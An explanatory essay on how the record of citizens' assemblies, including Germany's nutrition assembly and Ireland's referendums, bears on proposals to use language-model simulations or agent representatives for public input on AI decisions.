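# What the uptake record of citizens' assemblies predicts for simulated public input on AI

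## Citizens' assemblies, simulated publics and the meaning of uptake

A citizens' assembly is a body of ordinary people, drawn by lottery, who learn about a public question, discuss it over several days and recommend an answer to whoever convened them. The lottery is usually stratified, meaning that organisers adjust the draw until the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. Political scientists call selection by lot *sortition*. Assemblies are one kind of *mini-public*. Others include citizens' juries, which are smaller, and deliberative polls, in which a random sample answers the same questionnaire before and after hearing balanced information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 716 such processes in 28 of its members between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 randomly selected participants.

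Some citizens' assemblies have led to changes in the law, and others have produced reports that nobody acted on. AI developers and researchers now propose that language models, the systems behind chatbots, could stand in for a deliberating public, or represent its members, on questions about how AI should behave. The record of human assemblies bears on whether anyone would act on the models' recommendations and whether people outside the process would accept them.

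Assemblies are slow and expensive. They typically have 50 to 150 members, according to *Citizens' assemblies*, an explainer by the Institute for Government, a British think tank. The 89 assemblies in its analysis of OECD data averaged 85 members and nine meeting days over 17 weeks. The average cost, where organisers reported one, was about £758,000. A citizens' jury cost about £84,000.

### From commission to official reply

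The German parliament's assembly on nutrition, which met from September 2023 to January 2024, went through every stage and is documented in detail. Most of what follows comes from the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bürgergutachten* (2024), the report of the assembly members' recommendations.

On 10 May 2023 the Bundestag voted to set up the assembly and asked it what the state should and should not do about the way people eat, with prompts on labelling, taxation and food waste. By setting the question, the commissioning authority (the body that sets up the process and receives its results) also decided which topics were excluded. Many assembly members cared most about education. Several complained when they learned that the federal states are responsible for schools and that recommendations on schools would achieve nothing in the Bundestag.

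Organisers first drew just over 80 municipalities by lot, then drew 19,327 residents aged 16 or over from the local registers and invited them. Of these, 2,220 volunteered. A computer then assembled 1,000 possible groups of 160 people, each matching the population on age, sex, region, size of municipality and education, and the president of the Bundestag drew one of these groups in public. The matching cut the share of people with tertiary education from 71.5% of the volunteers to 26.3% of the final group. Parliament had also asked for a representative share of vegetarians (16 members) and vegans (4). But almost nine in ten of those invited never volunteered, and people willing to give up three weekends may differ from their neighbours in ways that registers don't record and quotas can't correct.

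In the learning phase, members heard experts with opposing views. A board of eleven scientists, nominated by the parliamentary groups, checked that the selection was balanced, and fact-checkers were available to answer questions. Members also visited a dairy farm and a food bank's distribution centre, and tried to buy dinner for a family of four with nine euros. They held their discussions in groups of seven or eight, which the organisers reshuffled at random for most of the process. Each group had a professional moderator to see that everyone spoke. Over three weekends in Berlin and six online evenings, members narrowed more than 70 suggested topics to twelve draft recommendations. Two of the drafts contradicted each other because the group working on a sugar tax had split evenly, so half wrote the case for it and half the case against.

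Illness and a rail strike reduced the final vote to 113 members. A recommendation passed if more than half of those entitled to vote supported it, and members then scored the successful ones by importance. The nine highest-scoring recommendations went to parliament as the core result, with free school and nursery lunches for all children ranked first. Each of the nine had between 71% and 89% in favour. Neither draft recommendation on a sugar tax passed.

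Parliament took almost a year to reply. It first debated the report on 14 March 2024, and the debate mainly exposed disagreement about the worth of such assemblies and about who was responsible for carrying out the proposals, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundestagsdebatte über Empfehlungen zur Ernährung* (2024). Parliament then referred the matter to its food and agriculture committee. The committee's closing account, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachstandsbericht des Ausschusses für Ernährung und Landwirtschaft* (2025), records public hearings on four of the nine recommendations. The early end of the parliamentary term prevented work on the rest, and no majority supported any decision beyond taking note. The recommendations were not implemented before the election, as a German website about citizens' assemblies reported in *Ideas on nutrition not implemented before election* (2025).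 That summer the new president of the Bundestag dissolved the staff unit that organised its assemblies, according to the same site's *‘A terrible signal’* (2025).

This process was careful by the usual standards of design. In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a comparative study for the OECD, Chwalisz drew up principles of good practice from 289 cases. These include a clearly defined question, a representative lottery, at least four full days of meetings in person, and an organising team at arm's length from the authority. The authority should also commit in public to respond to the recommendations or act on them, and should report regularly on progress. In Ireland, the government must explain why it rejects a recommendation.

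### Uptake as a ladder

*Uptake* is what the commissioning authority does with a recommendation. It comes in degrees, and much confusion about whether assemblies "work" arises because people have different degrees in mind. Giving no response at all falls below the lowest degree.

| Rung | What has happened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned reply | The authority has answered the recommendation and given its reasons | Whether anything will follow |
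| Partial or modified adoption | The authority has carried out part of it, or an altered version | Whether the alteration defeats the purpose |
| Full implementation | The authority has done what the recommendation asked | Whether the assembly was the cause |
| Referendum won | Voters have approved the recommendation | Whether the vote binds anyone, and whether law follows |

The referendum ranks highest because it adds the consent of people outside the assembly. Most recommendations never need one, and winning one does not guarantee that a proposal becomes law. In British Columbia, most voters backed an assembly's proposal that was never enacted.

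Formal acceptance of a proposal should be grouped with the replies. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed 571 proposals from many kinds of local participation exercises in three Spanish regions and sorted them into rejected, partially implemented or modified, and fully implemented. If officials accepted a proposal and then did nothing, the study counted it as not implemented. The middle category is broad and includes programmes that an authority started and then abandoned, as well as an activity that residents wanted on weekdays but got only at weekends.

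The German committee papers show how agreement may not lead to action. On better meals in hospitals and care homes, the Green group said it shared the assembly's aim. The Social Democrats called the recommendation highly relevant but said parliament had little legal room to act, because self-governing bodies in the health system set the standards. An authority may also lack the money, or lose office before the work is done. Accepting a recommendation takes little effort at the time, which is a reason to record acceptance separately from action.

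An authority can reply warmly to every recommendation and still carry out only the ones that suit it. This is *cherry-picking*, and a count of adopted proposals alone will not reveal it. The promise to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention unfiltered was in effect a promise not to cherry-pick.

Policy can also match an assembly's recommendations without the assembly having had much influence. *Deliberation and Policy-Making* (Jacquet and van der Does, 2020) reviewed 131 publications on how mini-publics affect policy and found that they covered three kinds of effect: congruence, where decisions match the recommendations; consideration, where politicians or the press take the recommendations into account; and structural change in how policy is made. One can occur without the others. After a deliberative poll on Canadian energy policy, the decisions matched what participants had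 recommended, but a closer study traced them to bargaining among politicians and interest groups, in which the poll played a marginal role. The nutrition assembly got hearings but no matching decision. Far less is known about lasting effects than about immediate ones, because only 16 of the 131 publications dealt with structural change.

### Two senses of legitimacy

Uptake concerns what authorities do, while legitimacy concerns whether they, or the assembly, have the right to do it. Writers use "legitimacy" in two senses. *Perceived legitimacy* is how far people regard a decision, or the way it was made, as fair and acceptable, which surveys can measure. *Normative legitimacy* is a procedure's right to settle a matter, whatever people think of it, so surveys cannot establish it. People may, for example, see a rigged process as fair or distrust a sound one.

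Theorists disagree about how much influence mini-publics should have, and Jacquet and van der Does summarise the main positions. James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, holds that a well-designed mini-public shows what the people would think if they had the time, resources and motivation to consider an issue carefully, and so should shape decision-makers' views. Cristina Lafont objects that this may bypass debate in the wider public and create a new elite detached from it. John Parkinson points out that members are not formally accountable to other citizens, since nobody elected them or can remove them. Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick would keep mini-publics purely advisory, because nothing guarantees that members will set aside their private interests or that the officials organising the debates will not manipulate them. In practice, even the best-established assemblies have had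 only an advisory role.

Evidence on perceived legitimacy should be sorted by whether the people surveyed took part. Assembly members have spent weeks in moderated conversation with people unlike themselves, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what non-participants think. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* reports that surveys taken before and just after a mini-public tend to show real short-term effects on participants. For that review, van der Does and Jacquet gathered 60 studies of longer-lasting effects and of effects on non-participants, and they judged the evidence for most of these effects tentative. Yet non-participants matter most for a decision that binds a whole population, and in the German case they were everyone except 160 people.

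### Four uses of language models

Small groups can deliberate well but include almost nobody, while referendums and online consultations include many people but allow little deliberation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, calls this tension the central structural problem that AI-assisted deliberation promises to ease, "with varying degrees of credibility". At least four different methods are called AI-assisted deliberation, and they differ in how much of the result still comes from living people.

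A model can mediate a discussion among humans. In the "Habermas Machine", a system built by researchers at Google DeepMind, participants write down their opinions, the model drafts statements that the group might agree on, and participants criticise the drafts. Participants often preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators. People supply every opinion and objection during the process, which preserves the human contribution but limits the scale, because people have to take part for each question.

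"Silicon sampling" estimates how people would answer a survey without asking them. Researchers instruct a model to answer as a person with a given profile, such as a retired woman in a small town, and repeat this across thousands of profiles. Such a *persona agent* takes no instructions from the kind of person it imitates. Humans contributed only the text and survey data from which the model learned. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) separates two abilities that silicon sampling tends to conflate: giving the opinion that a certain kind of person holds, and revising that opinion as such a person would after hearing new information. A model may do well at one and badly at the other. An opinion poll needs only the first, while anything presented as deliberation needs both.

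An *agent representative* speaks for a particular person who has briefed it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes one design, which was tested at Google DeepMind. An agent interviews the person about the policy question, then joins a discussion in which each agent sends one message per round and a separate agent redrafts the policy based on those messages. The person contributes only through the interview, so the agent has to guess how they would reply to any argument first raised later. An agent counts as a representative only if a real person briefed it. In the paper's first experiments, the agents interviewed invented personas, so the whole exercise was a simulation.

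A *simulated deliberation* is a debate among persona agents whose outcome is presented as what a deliberating public would conclude. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used a simple form of it. Six agents with Korean profiles, three on each side of a policy question, spoke once per round for three rounds, each reading the full transcript before its turn. The paper distinguishes two standards for judging the result. The normative standard is whether the exchange was balanced, inclusive and responsive to reasons. The descriptive standard is whether it resembles what real people would have done. This requires at least that the agents' opinions be distributed across social groups as the population's are, and that the agents respond to one another. A simulation with excellent arguments could meet the normative standard and still misrepresent the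 public.

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote the fullest early plan for such a system in a personal capacity. *사회적가치도입을위한제안* (Leike 2023, the Korean translation of an English essay) proposes that developers collect questions of value that a chatbot faces and pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI help in finding the facts. The developers would record these discussions and train a model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's life and convictions. For a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds would deliberate, and a voting rule or a negotiated compromise would produce an answer. People would take part in the recorded discussions and in the real mini-publics that developers use to check some results, but not in the deliberation on the new question.

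Leike's reason was scale, since a real mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and training a model may involve millions of small value judgements. Leike wanted a cheap approximation, but wrote that people should always be involved in important decisions. Leike lists legitimacy among the plan's weaknesses, because people do not actually take part and most would not understand the technology that replaces them. Blame is another listed weakness, because if the answer turns out badly, no person will have made the decision.

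### What an AI value decision looks like

An *AI value decision* is a choice about how an AI system should behave, or which risks its makers may take, that reasonable people could dispute even if they had the same information. Leike's examples include whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke and how it should answer questions about abortion. Developers settle many such questions in a written specification, sometimes called a constitution, that lists the values and behaviour they want. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* explains an OpenAI method in which developers gather prompts from morally grey areas and have a model reason about them with the specification in view. The answers then become training material, so a single sentence in the specification can affect a very large number of conversations.

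Other decisions concern money and risk. Anthis and colleagues asked agents to divide a safety budget among four priorities. For privacy, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. The researchers chose a format with trade-offs because agents drafting open-ended policy had agreed almost at once. In that open-ended task, the agents wrote rules for swarms, which are large groups of AI agents working together. Their proposals included human approval before any high-stakes action and protections modelled on those for whistleblowers.

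The commissioning authority for decisions like these is often a company. According to *AI and Democratic Publics*, AI labs have funded research on democracy, which they define in terms of deliberation and sortition, so they already use the vocabulary of citizens' assemblies. The ladder of uptake can also be applied to these companies, provided that acceptance and implementation are kept distinct. A company accepts a recommendation when it adds a public's preferred rule to its specification, and implements it only if training then makes the model follow the rule in use.

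## Four views on whether AI can stand in for a deliberating public

A company that wants the public's view on a rule for its model has to decide whom to ask. Some researchers would have models deliberate in the public's place on questions too small and too numerous for people to discuss. Others would give each person an agent to speak for them. A third group would use simulations only to inform human discussion, and a fourth wants real assemblies, including a global one, for the largest decisions about AI. These views partly concern different decisions, so one person could hold several. Evidence from human assemblies or from tests of language models could support or undermine the premises of each view.

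### Substitution: a simulated public for every question

Leike's plan distinguishes fitting a model to the person using it, which developers can largely leave to that person's settings, from choosing the defaults and limits that apply to everybody, which requires finding out what a group of people wants. According to Leike, technology companies mostly made those group-wide choices alone in 2023, and the OpenAI staff who wrote the content policy often disagreed about it. Leike feared that without a better process, commercial incentives would determine the choices. A democratic process could write general rules but could not judge every example that developers use to train a model to follow them, so the simulated public would judge examples in its place.

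To collect the questions, developers would hire people to flag chatbot conversations that touch on politically sensitive subjects, fall into grey areas of the content policy, or show potentially controversial default behaviour. The collection would exclude mathematics problems and plain questions of fact.

An AI research assistant would write the participants a briefing like a Wikipedia article, covering the main arguments and scientific uncertainties, so they could focus on weighing values. Leike would have participants describe themselves in prose instead of listing demographic traits, because people with the same traits often disagree.

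Developers need to know how well a trained model imitates the participants. They learn little from the usual training measure, how closely the model predicts the recorded words, because the exact wording hardly matters. Participants could instead score how well the model represents them. The measure closest to Leike's purpose is whether a simulated mini-public reaches the same decision as a real one on the same question. This is also the most expensive measure, because it requires convening a real mini-public.

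Leike concedes that the answer depends heavily on the rule used to combine the simulated participants' views. An ordinary vote tends to override a minority that cares intensely. Quadratic voting gives each voter a budget of credits and charges n² credits for n votes on one issue, so four votes require sixteen credits. A minority can spend heavily on the issue that matters most to it. Real voters have an incentive to trade votes secretly under this method, but a simulation can rule that out. Developers could also rerun a deliberation with a different mix of participants to see whether the answer changes.

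Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT answer that lets a user dispute it. A simulated mini-public then discusses whether the answer was appropriate, and the user can read the transcript or join in. If the mini-public finds fault with the answer, the case can go to human reviewers and then be used in training. The discussion would take minutes or hours instead of the weeks or months a human one takes. Leike estimated that a dollar's worth of computing in 2023 could simulate a discussion that would take people tens of hours. Every dispute would go through the same procedure, so users who complain most often or most forcefully would not pull the model towards their own values.

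The argument for substitution has five premises:

1. AI systems face far more value questions than people could deliberate on, and written rules leave many of them open.
2. On those questions, the realistic alternative to a simulated public is a decision by company staff or by commercial pressure.
3. A model trained on recorded deliberations can predict what a real mini-public would conclude about a question that none has discussed.
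4. Developers can catch the model's failures by putting a sample of the questions to real mini-publics.
5. People will come to trust the process if they can inspect its transcripts and if its predictions prove good.

"Substitution" describes only part of what Leike wanted, since people would still make the important decisions. But the line between important and small questions is hard to draw. One of Leike's examples of an everyday value question is how a chatbot answers a question about abortion, and that answer may reach millions of people. Whoever sorts the questions has considerable power, and under Leike's plan that would presumably be the developer.

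The fourth premise also conflicts with an advantage Leike sees in the plan, which is that a simulation could include perspectives too rare for any recruiter to find. Leike acknowledges that developers can check a simulated group against reality only if real people with the same backgrounds could meet. The rarest perspectives would therefore be the hardest to check. They would also be the most likely to be simulated wrongly, because the model's training data contains few examples of them.

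Leike's subtitle refers to "coherent extrapolated volition", an older idea in AI safety that a system should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The 2023 plan is less ambitious. It would represent the values people hold now, and developers would have to record new deliberations if those values changed. Leike also considers making the simulated participants smarter than the people they imitate, to handle technical questions. But education tends to change people's values. A participant who understood a difficult subject much better than the original person might disagree with that person, and no one could tell whether the disagreement came from insight or error.

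### Amplification: an agent for every person

Anthis and colleagues are more concerned with people's limited time and training. Unlike the Habermas Machine, which needs people present for every question, an agent that has interviewed someone can keep contributing after that person leaves. Anthis and colleagues think these agents could join more discussions than a person could attend, take part in technical discussions that a person would need training for, and enter discussions that depend on information a company or government can't readily share. For example, a lab might let agents read an unpublished risk assessment that it would never send to several hundred members of the public.

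The nearest human equivalent of a software delegate is a lawyer, who is committed to one client's interests and can act in settings where the client would not know what to do. The idea of such delegates is older than the technology that makes them plausible. In 2019, César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen would have a digital twin to take part in politics on their behalf.

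Supporters can also argue that agents might deliberate on fairer terms than people do. Critics have long complained that high-status speakers dominate ordinary deliberation. In the design by Anthis and colleagues, agents get equal turns and write under aliases that hide their clients' sex and social standing.

The argument depends on these premises:

6. Many decisions about AI would otherwise involve no member of the public at all, because the discussions are too many, too technical or too secret.
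7. An interview tells an agent enough to argue for a person on points that the person has never considered.
8. The people represented regard their agents' work as effective and fair.
9. An agent's influence reflects its client's views, whatever instructions it has received and whichever model it runs on.

The ninth premise is already in doubt, because agents instructed to be wordier or less cooperative had more influence in simulated trials. People who know how to instruct an agent well might therefore gain the same advantage that confident speakers have in a meeting.

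Of the three uses, confidential discussions are the hardest to defend. After an ordinary discussion, clients can read the transcript and complain that the agent misrepresented them. After a technical one, they can read the transcript but may not be able to judge it. After a confidential one, they can't see the evidence or how the agent interpreted it, so they must trust whoever runs the system, which may be the company whose decision is under discussion. Human representatives can also receive secret information, but they can resign or warn others if something is wrong.

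Still, unlike Leike's simulated participants, an agent representative has a living client who can object. Anthis and colleagues call for cautious exploration of their method and describe it as "an amplifier of human input rather than a replacement". Whether it remains an amplifier depends partly on how often people renew their instructions, because an agent working from a two-year-old interview would be close to a persona agent.

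### Support: simulations that decide nothing

Rountree and Gastil, two American communication scholars, support simulated deliberation but reject simulated decisions. In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (2026), they had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent people with a stake in school mental health care and write out their discussion. The invented parent argued for equal access to care, and the student for counsellors who understood pupils' cultures. A teacher asked whether parents always have a right to know what their child tells a counsellor. The conversation was much tidier than a human one, but Rountree and Gastil think it did bring out competing values. They leave open whether a model can reproduce the good judgement that deliberation is supposed to produce.

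One use they propose is training facilitators, the people who run small-group discussions. A trainee would watch a simulated discussion, interrupt it as a facilitator would, and see how the characters reacted. The trainee could then try a different approach with the same group.

The other main use Rountree and Gastil propose for simulated deliberation is consultation in an emergency. Oregon's citizens' assembly on recovery from COVID-19 met in July and August 2020, which was fast for an assembly but too late to prevent the main conflicts between public safety and personal liberty. Rountree and Gastil imagine a health official in a small country who prepares and tests prompts before the next pandemic. When a new virus appears, a model drafts a debate about quarantine, travel and vaccination within minutes. The official spends an hour editing a five-page summary and sends it to the affected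 communities, which respond within 72 hours. The simulation gives people something specific to criticise, and the official hears from real people before acting.

Rountree and Gastil draw on the political scientist Simon Niemeyer, who describes mini-publics as bodies for "deliberation-making" rather than decision-making. Mini-publics sift existing arguments so that the wider public can weigh them, and a simulation could do the same. Letting a simulation decide would be what Cristina Lafont calls an anti-democratic shortcut, because citizens would have to defer blindly to a program's output. Lafont first made this objection to human mini-publics, but it applies more strongly to a model because assembly members can at least explain themselves to their neighbours.

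Other writers would keep models out of formal decisions, such as votes and legislation, but welcome them in the informal debate around those decisions. They argue that people who disagree deeply and have unequal power need a fair and open procedure to settle their differences. They think this procedure has value apart from the quality of its results, so correctly predicting the result is no substitute for it. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels, contributors to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, object to simulations that replace genuine participation with algorithmic representations of citizens' voices.

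Put as premises, the position is as follows:

10. A public decision gets part of its authority from the people who took part in making it, so even a perfect prediction of their decision would lack that authority.
11. Citizens must be able to examine and contest the reasons for a decision, and a model's workings are too obscure to allow this.
12. Deliberation benefits those who take part, for example by increasing their knowledge and political trust, and a discussion among models cannot do this.
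13. Officials who use simulations as an aid will not let them become a replacement.

The last of these is the most fragile, as Rountree and Gastil's own essay illustrates. They write that AI should not replace engagement with real people, but they also suggest that simulations could be used instead of advisory mini-publics where a local government or organisation is short of money. Since citizens' assemblies are almost always advisory, a rule that simulations may only advise would still allow them to replace nearly every assembly.

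Rountree and Gastil would require users to disclose the model, the prompts, what they know of the training data and how many times they ran the simulation. The number of runs matters particularly because an official could run a simulated debate twenty times and publish the most convenient version, which nobody could afford to do with a human assembly.

### Human assemblies: a witness that rivals can believe

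The most ambitious case for human assemblies concerns the pace of AI development. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of the most capable models, and the heads of rival companies quickly agreed, but the race continued. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, explain why agreement among executives was not enough (Landemore 2026). They describe two linked races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials resist binding rules by arguing that China would win if they slowed down, so the companies' best excuse is the race between countries.

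Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game theory problem named after a parable by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and if one does, the stag escapes. All the hunters would rather have the stag, and one settles for a hare only if he stops trusting the others.

Whether a lab should slow down depends on how much it trusts its rivals to do the same. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth S to the lab, racing is worth a smaller amount H whatever the others do, and slowing down while a rival races is worth nothing. If the lab believes all the others will slow down with probability p, it can expect pS from slowing down and H from racing, so slowing down is better only if p is greater than H/S. If H is three-quarters of S, the lab must be more than 75% confident that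 every rival will slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is better even when the others are certain to slow down, so more trust would not change the lab's choice.

Landemore and Tang argue that raising p takes verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would help with verification. But if the labs engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, those evaluators cannot reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the labs and national governments. A simulated assembly would be poorly suited to this role because it would probably run on a model built by one of the competing labs.

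In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to means of transport that range from bicycles to rockets. Tang wants to speed up translation and other uses known to be safe, and to move computing power to them from systems that nobody yet understands. To apply such a policy, someone has to decide which risks are acceptable, and Landemore and Tang want ordinary people involved in that decision.

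Opinion polls are a cheaper way to ask the public. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a survey in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards are put in place. Results like these show the general direction people favour, but not what the rules should be or who should write them. Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, likewise says that polls give only broad indications of how people might judge different proposals. An assembly has time to compare those proposals and hear the trade-offs of each.

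The idea of a global assembly predates the events of September. Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota argued in Fortune (2023) for random selection in AI governance, citing the pilot of a global climate assembly that met online in 2021. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, expected a global assembly to involve and educate millions of people. In 2026 a campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI was pressing to make local assemblies and global deliberation part of international negotiations.

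Their case needs the following to be true:

14. Labs and governments would prefer a shared slowdown to a race, and they race mainly because they distrust one another.
15. Rivals would believe a randomly selected body that is independent of them all.
16. Such a body could finish its work in time to affect the decisions that matter.
17. Those with the power to slow AI development would act on what it concluded.

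The fourteenth premise is open to challenge. Austin argues that financial and political incentives push everyone involved to accelerate, and quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as believing that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. If a company's leaders would rather win than slow down together, the company is not in a stag hunt, and a trusted witness would not change its choice.

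Citizens' assemblies take months even within one country. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore describes the ideal as in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly and preferably local referendums, but adds that there may not be time for it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that assemblies set the limits of emergency action in advance, so that officials can act quickly within boundaries the public has already discussed. This would suit a company's response to a dangerous model as well as a government's, but only if somebody had foreseen the emergency, at least in outline.

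### The sceptic's reply to all four

A sceptic can accept the points above about representation and still doubt that public input affects policy. The authority decides whether to consult, sets the question and the timing, and can choose which recommendations to follow. Suppose it already supports half of an assembly's recommendations. If it implements that half and drops the rest, an observer will record an uptake of 50%, although the assembly has influenced nothing. The Canadian energy poll fits this pattern, since policy matched the participants' views for other reasons.

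The objection adds two premises:

18. Authorities carry out the recommendations that they already wanted and neglect the others.
19. Whether the people consulted are real or simulated therefore makes no difference to policy.

If the sceptic is right, supporters of simulation have one less worry, because replacing human assemblies that have no influence would not reduce the public's influence. But simulation would make it much cheaper to manufacture public approval. An authority that wanted a particular answer could adjust the personas, the briefing or the voting rule until the simulation produced it. The case for amplification would also be weaker, since a person represented in a hundred discussions that change nothing is no better off than a person represented in one.

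The eighteenth premise is too simple because it assumes that authorities know what they want. Some are divided, and others want a change but are afraid of the voters. In either case, an assembly might decide the outcome without changing any politician's private opinion. Besides a count of adopted proposals, a fair test needs cases in which the authority was undecided or opposed beforehand, or comparisons with similar places that held no assembly.

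### Where the views part

Whether authorities would act on simulated public input depends largely on why they act on citizens' assemblies. They may think the advice is good, in which case an accurate simulation would serve them equally well at a fraction of the cost. They may fear the embarrassment of ignoring a hundred citizens who gave up their weekends and can complain to journalists. Persona agents cannot embarrass them in this way. Or a parliament may have committed in advance to reply or hold a vote. A company could make the same commitment about a simulated public, but it is less clear who would enforce it.

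Why outsiders accept a result is equally contested. Leike suggests that a mini-public appeals to them because anyone might have been selected and because people like them took part. Simulation removes the first reason, since nobody can be drawn by lot to sit in it. It might strengthen the second, since a user could write a page about their own life and watch a copy of themselves take part. Rountree and Gastil would expect that copy to count for little, because the person it copies took no part in the decision. Surveys can show which reaction is more common, but not whether the tenth premise is right, because that is a question of normative legitimacy.

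The four views also differ in the accuracy they require of a model. For Leike's plan, the model must predict the outcome of a whole group's discussion, including participants' changes of mind. An agent representative must represent one person accurately, and it can fail to do so even if the errors of many agents cancel out across a population. A simulation that helps people prepare for a debate mostly needs to cover the important arguments, so it could be useful even if it misjudged how many people take each side. Rountree and Gastil propose testing the more demanding claims against known patterns in human groups. For example, people who learn more about a policy are more likely to change their opinion of it, and a simulated group should show the same tendency. Supporters of human assemblies don't need an accurate model, but they do need a lottery that produces a fair sample of the public,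 and most people who are invited decline.

Finally, the views differ over who is bound by the result. A national assembly advises a parliament that its own citizens elected and can remove. A rule in a chatbot's specification applies to users in many countries, who elected neither the company nor the people whose recorded discussions trained the simulation. Those few recorded participants would have far more influence over the outcome than anyone else, as Leike admits. The invented people in Anthis and colleagues' first experiments matched the population of the United States, a small part of the public that a widely used model affects. A global assembly would come closest to representing everyone affected. But because it would be independent of all governments and labs, it would have to persuade authorities that had not commissioned it and would not be obliged to respond.

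## Ireland: assemblies linked to parliament and referendums

Irish voters have approved three constitutional changes that began as recommendations from bodies of randomly selected citizens, and have rejected three others. Any amendment to the Irish constitution needs a simple majority in a referendum. The legal scholar Fiona de Londras (2018) notes in *The Irish Referendum on Abortion* that citizens cannot force a referendum by petition, because the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, must first pass a bill. An assembly can propose a change, but ministers and legislators decide whether to put it to a public vote and how to word it.

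### Same-sex marriage

The Convention on the Constitution, which ran from 2012 to 2014, had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chairman. A polling company picked the citizens at random from the electoral register and balanced them by sex, age, region and social class. Parties nominated the politicians roughly in proportion to their seats. The government promised to respond to each of the Convention's reports within four months and to hold a parliamentary debate on it. If the government accepted a constitutional change, it would also say when the referendum would take place.

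The convention spent a single weekend, 13 and 14 April 2013, on same-sex marriage. Lawyers explained that the constitution protected only the family founded on marriage, and that the courts had always understood marriage as the union of a man and a woman. Members then heard from gay rights organisations, the Catholic bishops and several other groups, and discussed the question at small tables. The Convention on the Constitution (2013) reported that 79 members voted to let same-sex couples marry, 19 voted against and one had no opinion. Members also voted 78 to 17 for wording that would require parliament to pass the necessary law, rather than just allow it to, and 81 to 12 for new laws on the parentage and upbringing of children in these families.

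Parliament received the report on 2 July 2013, and on 5 November the cabinet agreed to hold a referendum by mid-2015. The Government of Ireland cited the Convention's 79% majority when it announced the decision to the Dáil, the lower house. The government dealt with the position of children in separate legislation, which allowed the minister to argue that the referendum was only about who could marry. In May 2015 voters approved the amendment by 1,201,607 votes to 734,300 (62.07%), according to referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-fourth Amendment of the Constitution (Marriage Equality) Bill 2015*. Parliament passed the Marriage Act later that year.

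The politicians in the Convention may have had more influence after the vote than during it. They could not have produced the majority alone, since at least 45 of the 66 citizens must have voted for same-sex marriage even if every politician and the chairman did too. But politicians who had sat through the hearings could explain the result to their parties, which would have to pass the bill and campaign for it. They may also have steered the discussion towards proposals that a government could accept, because they were practised speakers seated with people new to the subject. The published totals combine the two groups' votes, so these effects are conjecture.

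### Abortion

Abortion was a riskier issue for politicians. In 1983 two-thirds of voters had approved the Eighth Amendment, which gave "the unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's and so ruled out almost all abortions. In 2013 a government led by Fine Gael, a centre-right party, legislated for abortion where the woman's life was at risk. Several of the party's members of parliament left over even this limited law and founded a rival party. After the 2016 election Fine Gael needed the support of Katherine Zappone, an independent who made action on the amendment a condition of joining the government. *‘Systematizing’ constitutional deliberation* (Farrell, Suiter and Harris, 2018) describes how this bargaining, opinion polls and pressure from the United Nations put abortion first on the agenda of a new Citizens' Assembly.

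The assembly had 99 citizens, with a Supreme Court judge as chair. It had no politician members, and Farrell and colleagues suggest this was probably because many politicians wanted to keep their distance from abortion. Recruiters went door to door to find the citizens. Attendance was a weakness. Members received no payment, only 76 came to the first meeting, and organisers had to recruit 152 people in all over 15 months.

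Members spent five weekends on abortion and voted by secret ballot on 22 and 23 April 2017. The Citizens' Assembly's *Fifth Meeting of the Citizens’ Assembly on the Eighth Amendment* (2017) reports that members rejected keeping the Eighth Amendment in full by 79 to 12. They then voted by 50 to 39 to replace or amend it instead of deleting it, and by 51 to 38 to replace it with an explicit power for parliament to legislate. 64% favoured legislation that allowed abortion without restriction as to reasons. Of that group, 48% wanted a limit of 12 weeks of pregnancy, 44% wanted 22 weeks and 8% wanted no limit.

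The assembly's recommendations went well beyond what the main parties had been prepared to consider. According to de Londras, in 2016 the parties agreed on little beyond allowing abortion in cases of rape, incest and fatal foetal conditions. The Oireachtas referred the assembly's report to a special committee of members from both houses, which heard medical and legal experts over almost four months. Its first significant decision was to accept, by 15 votes to 3 with two abstentions, that the Eighth Amendment could not stay in full (The Irish Times, *Eighth Amendment committee accepts Citizens’ Assembly vote*). In December 2017 the committee backed repeal by 14 to 6 with one abstention, and abortion on request up to 12 weeks by 12 to 5 with four abstentions (Amnesty International, 2017).

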